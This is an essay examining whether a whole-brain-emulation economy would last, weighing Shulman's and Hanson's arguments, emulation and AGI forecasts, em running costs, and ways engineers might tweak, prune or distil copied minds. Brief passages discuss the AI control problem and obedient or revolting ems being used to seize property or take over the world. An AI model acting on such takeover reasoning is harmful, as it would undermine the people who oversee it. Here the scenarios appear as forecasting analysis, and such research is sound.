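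According to the summary, the second transition might also be safer if the project that led in emulation extended its lead and then developed AI with little disturbance from rivals. Emulation also looks better to people who are pessimistic about humans solving the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend. The summary adds that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who expect ems and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway, and less sense for people who worry about neuromorphic AI, which engineers would build on principles learned from brains without copying anyone's brain.

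The suggestion about a leading project depends on the kind of lasting advantage that Shulman proposed and Hanson denied. If em technology leaked quickly to competitors, they might race each other to build AI, and the second transition could be no safer than the first.

Bostrom's argument requires only that ems could build something better than themselves, so it gives a reason to expect the second transition even if ems could not be redesigned. But his sum of risks is the same whether that transition comes after one doubling of the economy or after twenty, so Shulman's argument about the workforce is still needed to show that the era would end soon.

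### Eviction

Shulman's other post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, explains why a small advantage could matter so much among ems. Ems' wages would be close to the cost of their hardware, so they would have little to spare, and a slightly more productive em could outbid them for the computers they ran on.

He gave the example of a server farm running millions of copies of Alice, a programmer expert in a language that is then replaced by a new one. Copies of Bob, who has learned the new language, offer to do the same work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. Shulman asked whether millions of people with the same skills and the same grievance would really let their landlord switch them off. He thought most ems would expect the same fate soon, and might unite to seize the investors' property. The owners could prevent this only if they had reliable control over the ems,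 but then, Shulman argued, someone could use equally obedient ems to take over the world.

Hanson had answered a similar worry in the comments on his post. He wrote that firms would choose people to copy for their sanity and earning power, and that such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal to one another. He added that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also thought that wars were rare and becoming rarer, and that great inequality doesn't normally lead the poor to exterminate the rich.

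The political argument could imply a shorter or longer era. A revolt might destroy the em economy within weeks, but victorious Alices would have strong reason to forbid the development of ems that could replace them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, doubted that one country could keep such a ban for long. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed more productive ems would quickly overtake those that didn't, so the ban would have to be worldwide.

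### The reward for a small improvement

In the eviction example, Bob wins because he has trained in a new language. The same competition would reward anyone who altered an em to work slightly better. A reader made this argument in a comment on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed his book. Suppose researchers alter an em to do the same work with 10% less computing. Employers would have no reason to keep the old version, so copies of the new one could take over an industry. If the researchers charged a licence fee of 5% of its wages, they would receive 5% of everything the industry paid its workers until someone else made a better em. The reader concluded that many people would do such research and it would advance quickly.

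The expected profit is

p × f × W × T − C

where p is the chance of success, f the fee as a share of wages, W the industry's yearly wages, T the number of years before rivals catch up, and C the cost of the research. If an industry pays its ems $100 billion a year, a 5% fee brings in $5 billion a year. Even if a better em appeared after only a month, the fee would have earned more than $400 million. Research with a one-in-ten chance of success would be worth paying for if it cost less than about $40 million, and em researchers would be cheap.

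The argument is weaker if rivals can easily copy the improvement. If the improvement is a change to one number in the model of one type of cell, anyone who obtains the file can compare it with the original and make the same change in their own ems. T might then be days. Shulman expected unusually strong incentives for piracy, because em labour would make up a much larger share of a business's costs than software does now. He also pointed out that an improved em that reproduced as fast as it could would drive its own wages down to subsistence, leaving little money for the researchers.

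Researchers might still earn a return. A developer could keep the improved ems on its own computers and sell only their services. Or the improved em could belong to what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related ems who will each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its members could agree to limit their numbers, keep the price of their work high, and spend the profits on further research, without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

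A large group of copies would also benefit directly. Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 people to earn most of the wages, so each person's copies would receive roughly 0.1% of them on average. In an economy that paid ems $50 trillion a year, a 10% saving for one such group would be worth about $5 billion a year, even without licensing anything. Competition would pass much of this on to customers once other groups had made similar savings. Piracy therefore tends to lengthen the era by reducing the money for research, but also to shorten it by spreading each improvement to all ems much sooner.

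An improvement that works in only one job is less of a threat to the old ems. A cheaper em displaces a better one only if the saving is larger than the difference in skill. If the altered programmer used 10% less computing than an accountant em but got 15% less accounting done, it would need about 6% more computing for the same work, so it would not take over accounting. Shulman thought that some improvements would depend on the peculiarities of the person whose brain had been altered, while others would work in unrelated ems. If most depended on the person, researchers would have to repeat much of their work for each of the 1,000 people, and for many jobs the reward might not cover the cost.

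The larger weakness of the incentive argument is that an employer who wants a 10% saving might get it without redesigning minds, through better chips, more efficient emulation software that leaves the mind unchanged, or copies of a different person. Problems can also remain unsolved despite large rewards. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would have repaid an enormous research budget at any time in the past forty years, but nobody found one. The incentives give good reason to expect heavy spending on improving ems, but we can't infer from them how much of the money would go into redesigning minds or how soon that work would succeed.

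In the post, Hanson accepts that the most competitive minds would differ somewhat from ours. But he argues that human mental abilities evolved because they were useful, so engineers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to start from scratch. His argument is compatible with a very busy market in small improvements.

### Improvement by trial and error

Shulman describes a way to improve ems that could work even if nobody understood their code. Researchers could make thousands or millions of copies of an em, alter the software of each to imitate a drug, an operation or a genetic change, and test how well the copies worked. Most would probably be impaired or mentally ill. The researchers would delete those, copy the few that had improved, and repeat the process. The same procedure could find better ways to teach ems without changing their software.

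This resembles evolution, but the experimenters have the advantage of choosing the test and running each generation very fast. It is also an ethically terrible way to do research, and Shulman thought it would be feasible only with ems who were willing to let the researchers delete them. It is unclear whether it would produce more than modest gains. Trial and error works well when many small changes each help slightly, but badly when an improvement requires several changes at once that are each harmful without the others, which would be common in tangled code.

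### Tweaks, redesign and neither

Some of the gains that Shulman describes don't require altering minds. An employer could save an em in its most productive state, rested and alert, and start a fresh copy for every short task. He estimates that this might multiply productivity several times for work that takes less than an hour. The table sorts this and the other claims by how much change to an em each requires.

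| Claim | Change to the em's mind | Effect on the era |
|---|---|---|
| Employers use copies saved at their most productive | None | Ems become more productive and the era continues |
| Copied engineers make emulation software cheaper | None | Ems become more numerous and the era continues |
| A 10% cheaper em takes over an occupation | None, or a tweak | New ems displace older ones and the era continues |
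| Copied researchers write superhuman AI software | None | The era ends once the AI is cheap enough |
| Engineers enlarge or rewrite the brain | Redesign | The era ends once such minds are cheap enough |

The most direct argument for a short era is that millions of unmodified em copies might write the AI software that replaces them. This could happen even if Hanson is completely right that brains are too tangled to reorganise. His only counterarguments are his estimates of how slowly AI progresses and how little extra researchers would help.

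Enough tweaks could also end the era. Hanson allows for about a thousand useful ones. If each cut the cost of running an em by 0.1% and they all worked together, the cost would fall by a factor of 2.7. With cuts of 1% each, it would fall by a factor of more than 20,000. For ems to remain close to the originals in cost and ability, most of the thousand tweaks would have to be tiny, interfere with one another, or suit different jobs. Otherwise, researchers who never reorganised a mind could still produce ems so cheap that no unmodified copy could find work.

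## The case that AI or brain theory arrives before emulation

The arguments so far concern how long ems would keep their jobs, but two others imply that ems would never get them. One is that AI software will take over most work before ems become cheap. In the earlier formula, A would then come before S, and people could already redesign or replace the first em when it started running. The other is that researchers can't make good cell models without learning how brains think, and that people who had learned this would build neuromorphic AI before they finished an em.

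### The state of brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It divides the task into mapping the brain's wiring, recording its activity, and building a model from both.

Mapping has advanced furthest. In 1986 researchers published the complete connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. In a companion article for Asimov Press, Schons counts nine more worms and two fruit flies mapped since then. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, and one expected to finish correcting its map in 2026. Nobody has mapped a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, or a human brain, which has 86 billion.

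The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, so correcting the computer's tracing of one neuron can take a person 40 hours or more and cost about $1,000. At that price, the corrections for a human brain would cost $86 trillion. To map a whole brain for about a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the total cost to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

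The cost of mapping connectomes may fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, and that correcting errors in the tracing would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and about $100 million might be enough, although elsewhere in the article he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. He cites three advances. Expansion microscopy swells tissue to about twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that give each its own colour. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, reduces the correction people must do by about 80-fold.

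Recording is much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured every spike (the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires) from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes, and only while it is held still. In mice, microscopes can follow about a million neurons, taking about 20 readings a second from each. Schons calculates that a full recording of a human brain would require 17.2 trillion readings a second, about 860,000 times as many as in the mouse recordings.

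Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to last, so people who model large brains will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

Two models from 2024 show what researchers can already do. A group at Berkeley gave every neuron in the fruit fly's connectome a simple rule for when to fire, then sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons. The resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies as they fed. But the group had silenced most of the model's brain, and the model could not learn. At Fudan University in Shanghai, researchers simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed. The model is not a copy of a human brain, because they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of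 its real number of synapses.

### Forecasts for emulation and for AI

Schons gives these optimistic estimates, each of which assumes success with the smaller brains first:

| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | How far off he might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | Not stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
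| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

The human budget looks low even by his own figures. Scaling up from the mouse, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, not including the cost of modelling the cells.

He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would be a major scientific achievement, but it would lack the memories and training of a particular person, such as a contract lawyer, and Hanson's economy depends on copying skilled individuals.

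Other estimates are similar or later. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technical trends continued and there was enough funding. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date as 2064. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.

Forecasts for AGI vary widely. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with good forecasting records. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert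 is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees much faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which means it grows six- to eightfold in a year. But the measure is based mostly on software tasks, and nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete before it could replace most workers.

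The two sets of forecasts are linked, because AGI could help with emulation. Let E be the year in which researchers would emulate a human brain without AGI, G the year AGI arrives, and d the number of years AGI would need to produce an emulation. The first human emulation then appears in the year

min(E, G + d)

Emulation is about as likely as not to come before AGI if we combine Schons's optimistic date for emulation with the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AGI. If we instead use Sandberg's 2064 date for emulation, or assume AGI arrives in the 2030s, AI comes first by many years.

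If AI and the first em arrived at the same time, AI would still have the advantage, because the first em would be a laboratory project, and ems would have to become cheap before AI took the same jobs.

### From AGI to the first em

The most detailed estimate of d is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 under the username djbinder. This is almost certainly Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. His AI Frontiers profile, *Damon Binder*, lists the same background as djbinder's, in physics and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Binder calls his estimates rough. He worked on them with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which wrote most of the appendices, where the detailed calculations are.

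Binder assumes that superintelligent AI is available and that it removes every obstacle except slow physical work. Three stages remain:

1. Working out the update rules takes 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and Binder expects at least two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them.
2. Testing the method on a mouse takes 2 to 4 months. Someone has to scan the brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's.
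3. Scanning a human brain takes 2 to 4 months.

Each stage largely depends on the one before, so together they take 7 to 20 months. Binder estimates a total of about six months if almost everything goes right and, more realistically, more than twelve. But the memo's summary puts the delay at "several years", which would require repeated failures or extra tests on animals such as monkeys.

The first stage is the least certain. Schons and most others who have estimated the difficulty of emulation leave out long-term learning. An emulation without it might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Nobody has tried to measure the full update rules for even one type of neuron, and Binder doesn't know how many experiments that would take. A million experiments would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

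The scan would also be an industrial project. Binder calculates that a team would need about 16,000 microscopes to finish it in a year, of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers. Finishing in three months would take four times as many.

A superintelligent AI might find a quicker way to scan brains. Binder doubts it, because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from 1,200 cubic centimetres of brain, though he admits he has not looked hard for alternatives. A faster method would shorten d but would not put ems ahead of AI.

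Even a short delay could matter, because AI would keep improving during it. Binder thinks progress is unlikely to stall just when AI becomes able to build ems. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The first em might therefore arrive after AI had already run the economy for at least one doubling.

### The cost of running an em

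Binder starts from a fairly detailed brain model in the 2025 report. Running the model at human speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, nearly all of them used to update each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it could skip almost all of these updates.

Memory then becomes the main constraint, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, including the inactive ones. Binder measures hardware in H100s, a chip made by Nvidia that is widely used for AI. Each holds 80 gigabytes and costs about $2 an hour to rent, so the number of chips is roughly

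N = M ÷ 80 GB

where M is the memory an em needs. He gives three cases, which differ mainly in how many weak synapses engineers can delete without harming the mind:

| Synapses deleted | Memory | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has tested such deletions in a detailed brain simulation, so his central figure of $40,000 an hour already includes a saving that may not be achievable.

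Binder estimates that an em could run at up to about five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but with 20,000 chips the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, which is less time than a signal takes to travel between chips and back. Adding more of the same chips would not remove this limit, though special hardware might.

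Binder assumes that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. Running an em for an hour would cost $40,000 and produce one to five hours of work, so each hour of work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the professional. Ems would compare even worse with AI, because the chips that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Binder also cites a projection that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which together could run about 2,000 ems.

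These figures describe an early, wasteful em, and Hanson has always expected engineers to cut costs steeply after the first success. If an em costs 200 times as much as the professional, its cost must halve between seven and eight times to match. Binder mentions an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough for all the brain's mental functions, several hundred times fewer than his central case. If engineers could get near that figure and reduce the memory to match, perhaps by distillation, ems could cost less than people.

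Simplified ems would still have to cost less than AI, and Binder thinks that even much-simplified ones wouldn't, because evolution had to build the brain from living cells and devoted much of it to things other than abstract thought. This is a judgement about future AI that he doesn't derive from his calculations, but it doesn't require AI to be especially efficient. An AI that needed a thousand chips would cost far less than an em that needed 20,000 for the same work.

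### Understanding the brain first

Schons expects emulation to lead to an understanding of the brain, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects the understanding to come first. In *Randal Koene on brain understanding before whole brain emulation* (2021), he cites Koene, a neuroscientist who has long promoted emulation, in support of this view. The title of a 2023 post by Byrnes refers to his "pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering".

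The argument against an emulation era has four steps:

1. A scan leaves many properties of neurons uncertain, so the first models of a brain will malfunction.
2. To find the fault among billions of neurons, modellers have to know what the circuits are supposed to do.
3. Once they know how the circuits for learning and reasoning work, they can write programs that work the same way.
4. Those programs don't need a scan of anyone's brain or a faithful copy of anyone's memories, so they can be ready before the first em.

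*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post about the dangers of AI, makes a similar point about partial success. It argues that solving all the problems of emulation would be very good but solving only 5% to 95% of them would be bad, because getting some useful abilities out of the brain is easier than copying all of it. One commenter mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping the wiring of whole brains. If the commenter is right, much of the scanning could go ahead without giving AI developers a lead, and the risk would come mainly from research into what the circuits do.

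The worm seems to support the first two steps. Researchers have had a map of its wiring for forty years, and a computer chip from the 1980s could have simulated 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Yet nobody has produced a convincing emulation of it. The best model Binder found, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but can't learn. Schons blames a shortage of data, since no program can follow individual neurons reliably while the worm twists and turns. If he is right, better recordings would solve the problem without a theory of how the worm's brain works.

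The fruit fly model is evidence for the other side. Its makers got realistic feeding activity from a wiring map and a simple rule for each neuron, without a theory of the whole brain. But feeding takes only a moment, while learning over days depends on update rules, which the model lacked. Binder expects these rules to cause the most trouble.

He also describes a way to avoid the second step. Laboratories could grow each type of neuron separately, stimulate it in many ways and measure how it changes. With enough measurements, researchers could correct the cell models one type at a time without knowing what any circuit is for. This would probably be too slow and expensive for people, but AI might manage it. The method could still miss faults that appear only when billions of cells interact.

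The third step also looks doubtful given the history of AI. In an appendix to the memo, Claude sorts twenty major advances in neural networks by how much they drew on neuroscience. Claude puts two in the top group, the idea of a neural network and a design for recognising images, and finds a weak connection in five more and none in the other thirteen, which include the transformer design behind today's language models. Binder estimates that neuroscience now speeds up AI progress by about 3%, but thinks zero is the most likely figure.

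A rough classification made largely by an AI model is weak evidence, and earlier neuroscientists had no detailed brain models to learn from. But AI developers have done very well without such models. If they reach AGI by their present methods, neuromorphic AI won't be what prevents an emulation era. Byrnes's argument matters more if those methods stall or governments forbid them, and ems also have the best chance in those cases.

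### Hanson's reply

Hanson's main reply builds on his point that mental work is too varied for one technology to take over quickly. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he observes that some technologies almost eliminate their rivals, as asphalt did to gravel on busy roads, and that these tend to come from one or a few key innovations. Technologies that improve through many small innovations leave more room for older ones, and he puts software for mental work in this group. He calls it "crazy", though not impossible, to expect one team to find an insight that lets it build a system better than everyone at nearly everything.

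Hanson also thinks humans are losing jobs to computers partly because human brains can run only on biological hardware. Ems would run on the same chips as AI software, so they would not have that disadvantage. He therefore expects ems to win back many of the jobs that humans have lost. On this view, it doesn't matter much if AI gets a head start.

But sharing the same hardware helps ems only if they and AI need similar amounts of it, and on Binder's figures an em needs more than a thousand times as much as a current AI model. Hanson's argument about variety has also weakened. Since he wrote, companies have begun selling general AI models that can each write code, translate and do legal research. He could correctly answer that many teams built these models through many small improvements, but steady progress over the decades that emulation might take would be enough for AI to reach A before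 S.

Some work would remain for ems. Binder accepts that a copy of a particular person might be worth having for that person's identity or values. But ems doing only this work would be a minority of the workforce in an economy run by AI.

### A halt to AI development

Ems would have a much better chance of arriving first if governments stopped AI development and kept it stopped. Binder considers a worldwide moratorium in which researchers use the time to build emulations. He guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would help with AI safety and, if they would, a 10% chance of such a moratorium.

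He models the moratorium as having the same chance, h, of collapsing each month. If the first em takes T months to build, the chance that the moratorium lasts that long is

e^(−hT)

T, the time the moratorium must last, depends heavily on when it begins. Suppose such agreements last five years on average. If governments stop AI just after it becomes good enough to carry out Binder's three stages, T is about 12 months and the moratorium has an 82% chance of lasting long enough. If they stop it today and Schons's date of the late 2040s is right, T is more than twenty years and the chance is about 1%. Stopping AI at the later point is best for ems but also most dangerous, because governments would have to allow very capable AI for brain research while preventing anyone from improving it or using it for other work.

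Money spent on emulation beforehand would not help much. Binder estimates that an extra $100 million would bring the first em forward by about 0.3 months, because AI would redo most of what people had achieved. Even with the most favourable value of h, the extra money would raise the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point.

The moratorium would also have to last beyond the first em, until ems were cheap enough to do most of the world's work. If Byrnes is right, it would also have to cover neuromorphic AI. Inspectors would then need to distinguish laboratories that model learning in the cortex to copy a patient from those that model it to build a better learner, even though the two might write the same code for years.

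## How a copied brain could be changed

If ems become cheap before AI software takes their jobs, how long unmodified copies last will depend on what changes engineers can make to them. Some changes require far more knowledge than others. An engineer can adjust one number in a cell model with only a way to test the result, but she needs a theory of how minds work to build one on a new plan. Nobody has an em to experiment on, so the evidence has to come from drugs, implants, artificial neural networks, and computer models of flies and mice.

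### Tweaks found by trial and error

The trial-and-error method that Shulman describes suits the simplest tweaks, such as changing how quickly one type of synapse recovers after passing on a signal. An engineer could start two groups of copies from the same saved state, make the change in one group, and compare how well the two groups do the same work.

Drug trials follow the same logic but are much slower, partly because the people in them differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores within each group and δ the improvement that researchers hope to detect. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people each group needs is about

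n = 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a trial needs about 3,600 people in each group to detect a drug that adds one point. Copies of one em start out the same, so their scores would differ only because of chance events during the test. If those events produced a standard deviation of 3 points, 144 copies in each group would be enough.

Saved copies would also help. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to store an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. An engineer could replay the same morning's work under a hundred different settings. If an altered em began to behave strangely, the engineer could restore the last copy saved before that happened, whereas a doctor who stops a drug can't return the patient to the state he was in before he took it.

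The trial is precise, but it tests only one person, so the tweak may not work in others. Chance could also mislead the engineer. If she tried 1,000 useless tweaks and accepted any result that luck produces one time in twenty, about 50 would look useful. Retesting those 50 on fresh copies would expose most of them as useless with little extra work.

Combinations are a harder problem because two tweaks that each help alone may do harm together, and the thousand useful tweaks that Hanson allows for would form 499,500 pairs. At Binder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour for running an em, testing every pair for one hour would cost about $20 billion. If an em cost $10 an hour, the tests would cost about $5 million. The search would therefore speed up greatly as ems became cheaper.

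Extra copies don't speed up tests for effects that take time to develop, and a short test can miss those effects. A patient given the sedative midazolam before an operation may chat normally with the nurse and remember none of it afterwards. An em with a similar fault in its update rules could pass an hour-long test. Changes in temperament, or in the ability to learn a new job, might take subjective months to appear, because they build up over many days, each starting from where the last one ended. Six subjective months take less than five hours at Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human, but more than five weeks at Binder's limit of about five times.

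Employers could avoid much of this delay with temporary copies. Hanson expects many of these copies' tasks to last about a subjective hour, and a tweak that would damage an em after a month would not harm the work of a copy that ends the same evening. Employers could therefore start using tweaks on temporary copies after very short tests, but tweaks for the long-lived ems who train and manage would need the full months. Tests of tweaks against aging might take even longer. Hanson expects ems to become inflexible and uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, and an engineer who tried to delay this decline might have to wait subjective decades to find out whether she had succeeded.

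Evidence from drugs suggests that tweaks would achieve fairly little. Caffeine makes a tired person more alert, but no known drug makes a rested, healthy person much more intelligent. Evolution could also have shifted many of the same parameters, so anyone who expects easy improvements has to explain why it didn't. Sometimes there may be a good explanation, such as that a change that doubled neurons' energy use might have starved an ancestor but might add very little to the cost of running an em. Software would also let engineers alter one type of cell in one place, whereas a drug affects every cell it reaches that has the right receptor.

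### Larger and smaller brain regions

Hanson expects ems to expand or reduce particular brain regions, though this prediction has not been tested directly. He treats larger changes in brain size as a variation on his main scenario.

The difficulty is in connecting the new cells. Without connections they do nothing, and with random ones they add noise to a system that had learned to work without them. The engineer could instead duplicate cells that are already there. Suppose a neuron fires at rate r and passes a signal of w × r to the next neuron. If she adds an exact twin and halves the strength of both outgoing connections, the next neuron receives

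(w/2) × r + (w/2) × r = w × r

which is what it received before. In a simple model, a region could double in size this way without any change in how the em thinks or behaves.

The em wouldn't gain anything either until the twins began to do different things. Twins with the same inputs and update rules would keep changing in the same way, so the engineer would have to vary their inputs slightly or add some randomness. The em would then need accurate update rules and subjective months or years to learn to use the extra capacity. The engineer would also need to know what limits the ability she wants to improve. The brain needs the hippocampus to form new memories of events, but doubling it wouldn't help an em whose problem was how well the cortex stored those memories afterwards.

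Shrinking a brain region saves hardware but may destroy what the em knows. Memories seem to be spread over many synapses, so a smaller region might lose a little of everything. A test of job skills wouldn't detect losses unrelated to the job, such as a lawyer no longer recognising her sister.

Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees is only weak evidence that enlarging an em's brain would help. Human children learn everything with their large brains, whereas an adult em would get its new cells after decades of learning without them. Engineers might do better to scan a young person, but then they would have to wait for the em to grow up.

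### Pruning and distillation

Engineers might have to change ems substantially just to make them affordable. Binder's central cost estimate already relies on deleting some of the synapses.

An engineer could prune an em's brain without a theory of how it works, by deleting the weakest tenth of the synapses, testing the em, and repeating until her performance dropped. People who have lost large amounts of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak, which suggests that brains have some spare capacity. But a synapse may be weak because the em rarely uses the memory it belongs to, or because she hasn't yet learned something that would strengthen it, and short tests would miss either loss.

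Distillation replaces more of the original. Engineers would run the em in many situations, record its inputs and outputs, and train a smaller artificial network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They could do this for the whole mind or for one region at a time. Recordings of a region contain far more information than recordings of the em's speech and movements, because engineers could log every signal that enters or leaves the region. The optic nerve alone has about a million fibres.

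Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the danger of learning only from outward behaviour with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely make up an answer, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

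The closest anyone has come to distillation with real brain tissue is a "digital twin" of part of a mouse's brain, an artificial network that predicts what particular neurons will do. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching videos. The network has four parts. One calculates what the mouse could see, given the position of its eyes. Another adjusts for the mouse's running speed and pupil size. A large core processes the video, and the last part turns the core's output into a prediction for each neuron.

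The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, given how noisy neurons are. With the shared core, the network needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse to pass 0.65 on new videos, while networks trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with images unlike any in its training. For patches of moving stripes, the network with the shared core passed 0.55 after 16 minutes, while the single-mouse networks again needed more than an hour.

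These results are encouraging for copying short stretches of behaviour. The network learned roughly how thousands of neurons respond to what a mouse sees, and much of what it learned carried over from one brain to another. But it can't learn from experience as a mouse can, because its connections stay fixed after training. If a mouse watched the same video every day for a month, its responses might change, and the network would not reproduce the change.

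Copying years of development is much harder, because there are few examples to learn from. An em that runs for one subjective year provides about 31 million examples of what it does in a second, but only 365 examples of how a day changes it and one of how a year does. To learn how a person's beliefs and temperament develop, engineers would need many such years from copies that lived through different events. At $40,000 an hour, each subjective year would cost $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed. A thousand years of examples would cost at least $70 billion, and engineers would have to pay for them before they had the cheap version.

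Employers of temporary copies wouldn't need to wait for this, because a distilled lawyer who behaves correctly for an hour is useful even if nobody knows what she would be like in ten years. Distillation might therefore make ems cheap for short tasks long before anyone could make a cheap em that could work for a whole career.

A distilled em would no longer strictly be an emulation, because it would reach the same outputs by different internal steps. It might also be much easier to change. Hanson's argument that brains are too tangled to reorganise concerns the brain's own wiring, which distillation would replace. The new network might be just as hard to understand, but engineers could improve it by further training, since they already know how to retrain and extend artificial networks without understanding much of what happens inside them. A short-lived distilled em might therefore become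 the first redesigned mind, as a result of ordinary cost-cutting and without anyone setting out to redesign people.

### Artificial modules

Distilling one region and connecting the result to the rest of the em would replace part of the brain with an artificial module. Moravec's imagined surgeon did something similar to the whole brain, one clump of neurons at a time. A module could also add a new ability, such as exact arithmetic or perfect recall of documents.

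To replace a brain region faithfully with a module, engineers would have to know which signals cross the region's boundary and how the region changes as the em learns. They wouldn't need to know what the signals mean, because they could train the module to match recordings. Adding a new ability, such as a built-in calculator, would be harder because no recording shows what signals the cortex would receive from it. The engineers would have to work out which signals the em could understand, or rely on the em to learn them.

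Small errors could also grow. Brain regions send signals back to one another, so a module's mistakes would return to it as altered inputs. Suppose the module adds an error of size e at each step, and the rest of the brain multiplies any error already in circulation by k. After n steps the total is

e × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

The total never exceeds ten times e if k is 0.9, but it passes 1,000 times e within 50 steps if k is 1.1. A module that matched its region almost perfectly when tested alone could therefore still disrupt the em's thinking, so engineers would have to test it inside the working brain.

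Cochlear implants show how much a brain can adapt to an imperfect replacement. An implant does the work of thousands of damaged cells in the inner ear with at most about two dozen electrodes. Speech heard through it often sounds very strange at first, and many people need months to understand it well. An em with accurate update rules might adjust to a module in the same way. But an implant only supplies signals at the edge of the nervous system, while a module in the cortex would have to exchange signals with many other regions and keep learning along with them.

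The mouse network that Wang and colleagues built offers some support for standard modules, since one core worked for several animals and only the parts around it had to be fitted to each. If the same were true of human brains, engineers could develop a module once and adapt it to each em with little work. However, the core only predicted what neurons would do and never sent signals back into a brain.

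### A language for brain states

Hanson suggests that ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. This should work best for two recent copies of the same person, whose brains still correspond almost exactly. Different people have learned different patterns, so they would need a translation. If x is the pattern in one em's brain when she sees an object, and z is the pattern in another's, a translator is a rule T such that

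T(x) = z

for a large number of objects. To be useful for conversation, it would also have to work for things that the second em had never seen. In a comment on Hanson's *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a reader proposed building those patterns by combining ones that the second em already had.

In the post, Hanson looks for clues about what might follow the em era. He finds that one innovation in calculating and one in communicating appeared around the middle of each past era and gradually became important. Foragers evolved reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and people in the industrial era developed computers and electronic communication. None of these innovations changed the growth rate of its own era, but each pair seems to have been essential to the next era.

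Hanson infers that ems might also develop such a pair, and that it might make the next era possible. His first candidate is a better language for expressing and manipulating something like brain states, which would let ems share thoughts directly and use extra hardware to help them work out useful ones. The second is something like a combinatorial prediction market, in which people bet on combinations of events and the prices summarise what they collectively believe. This would change how ems pool their knowledge but would not alter the minds themselves.

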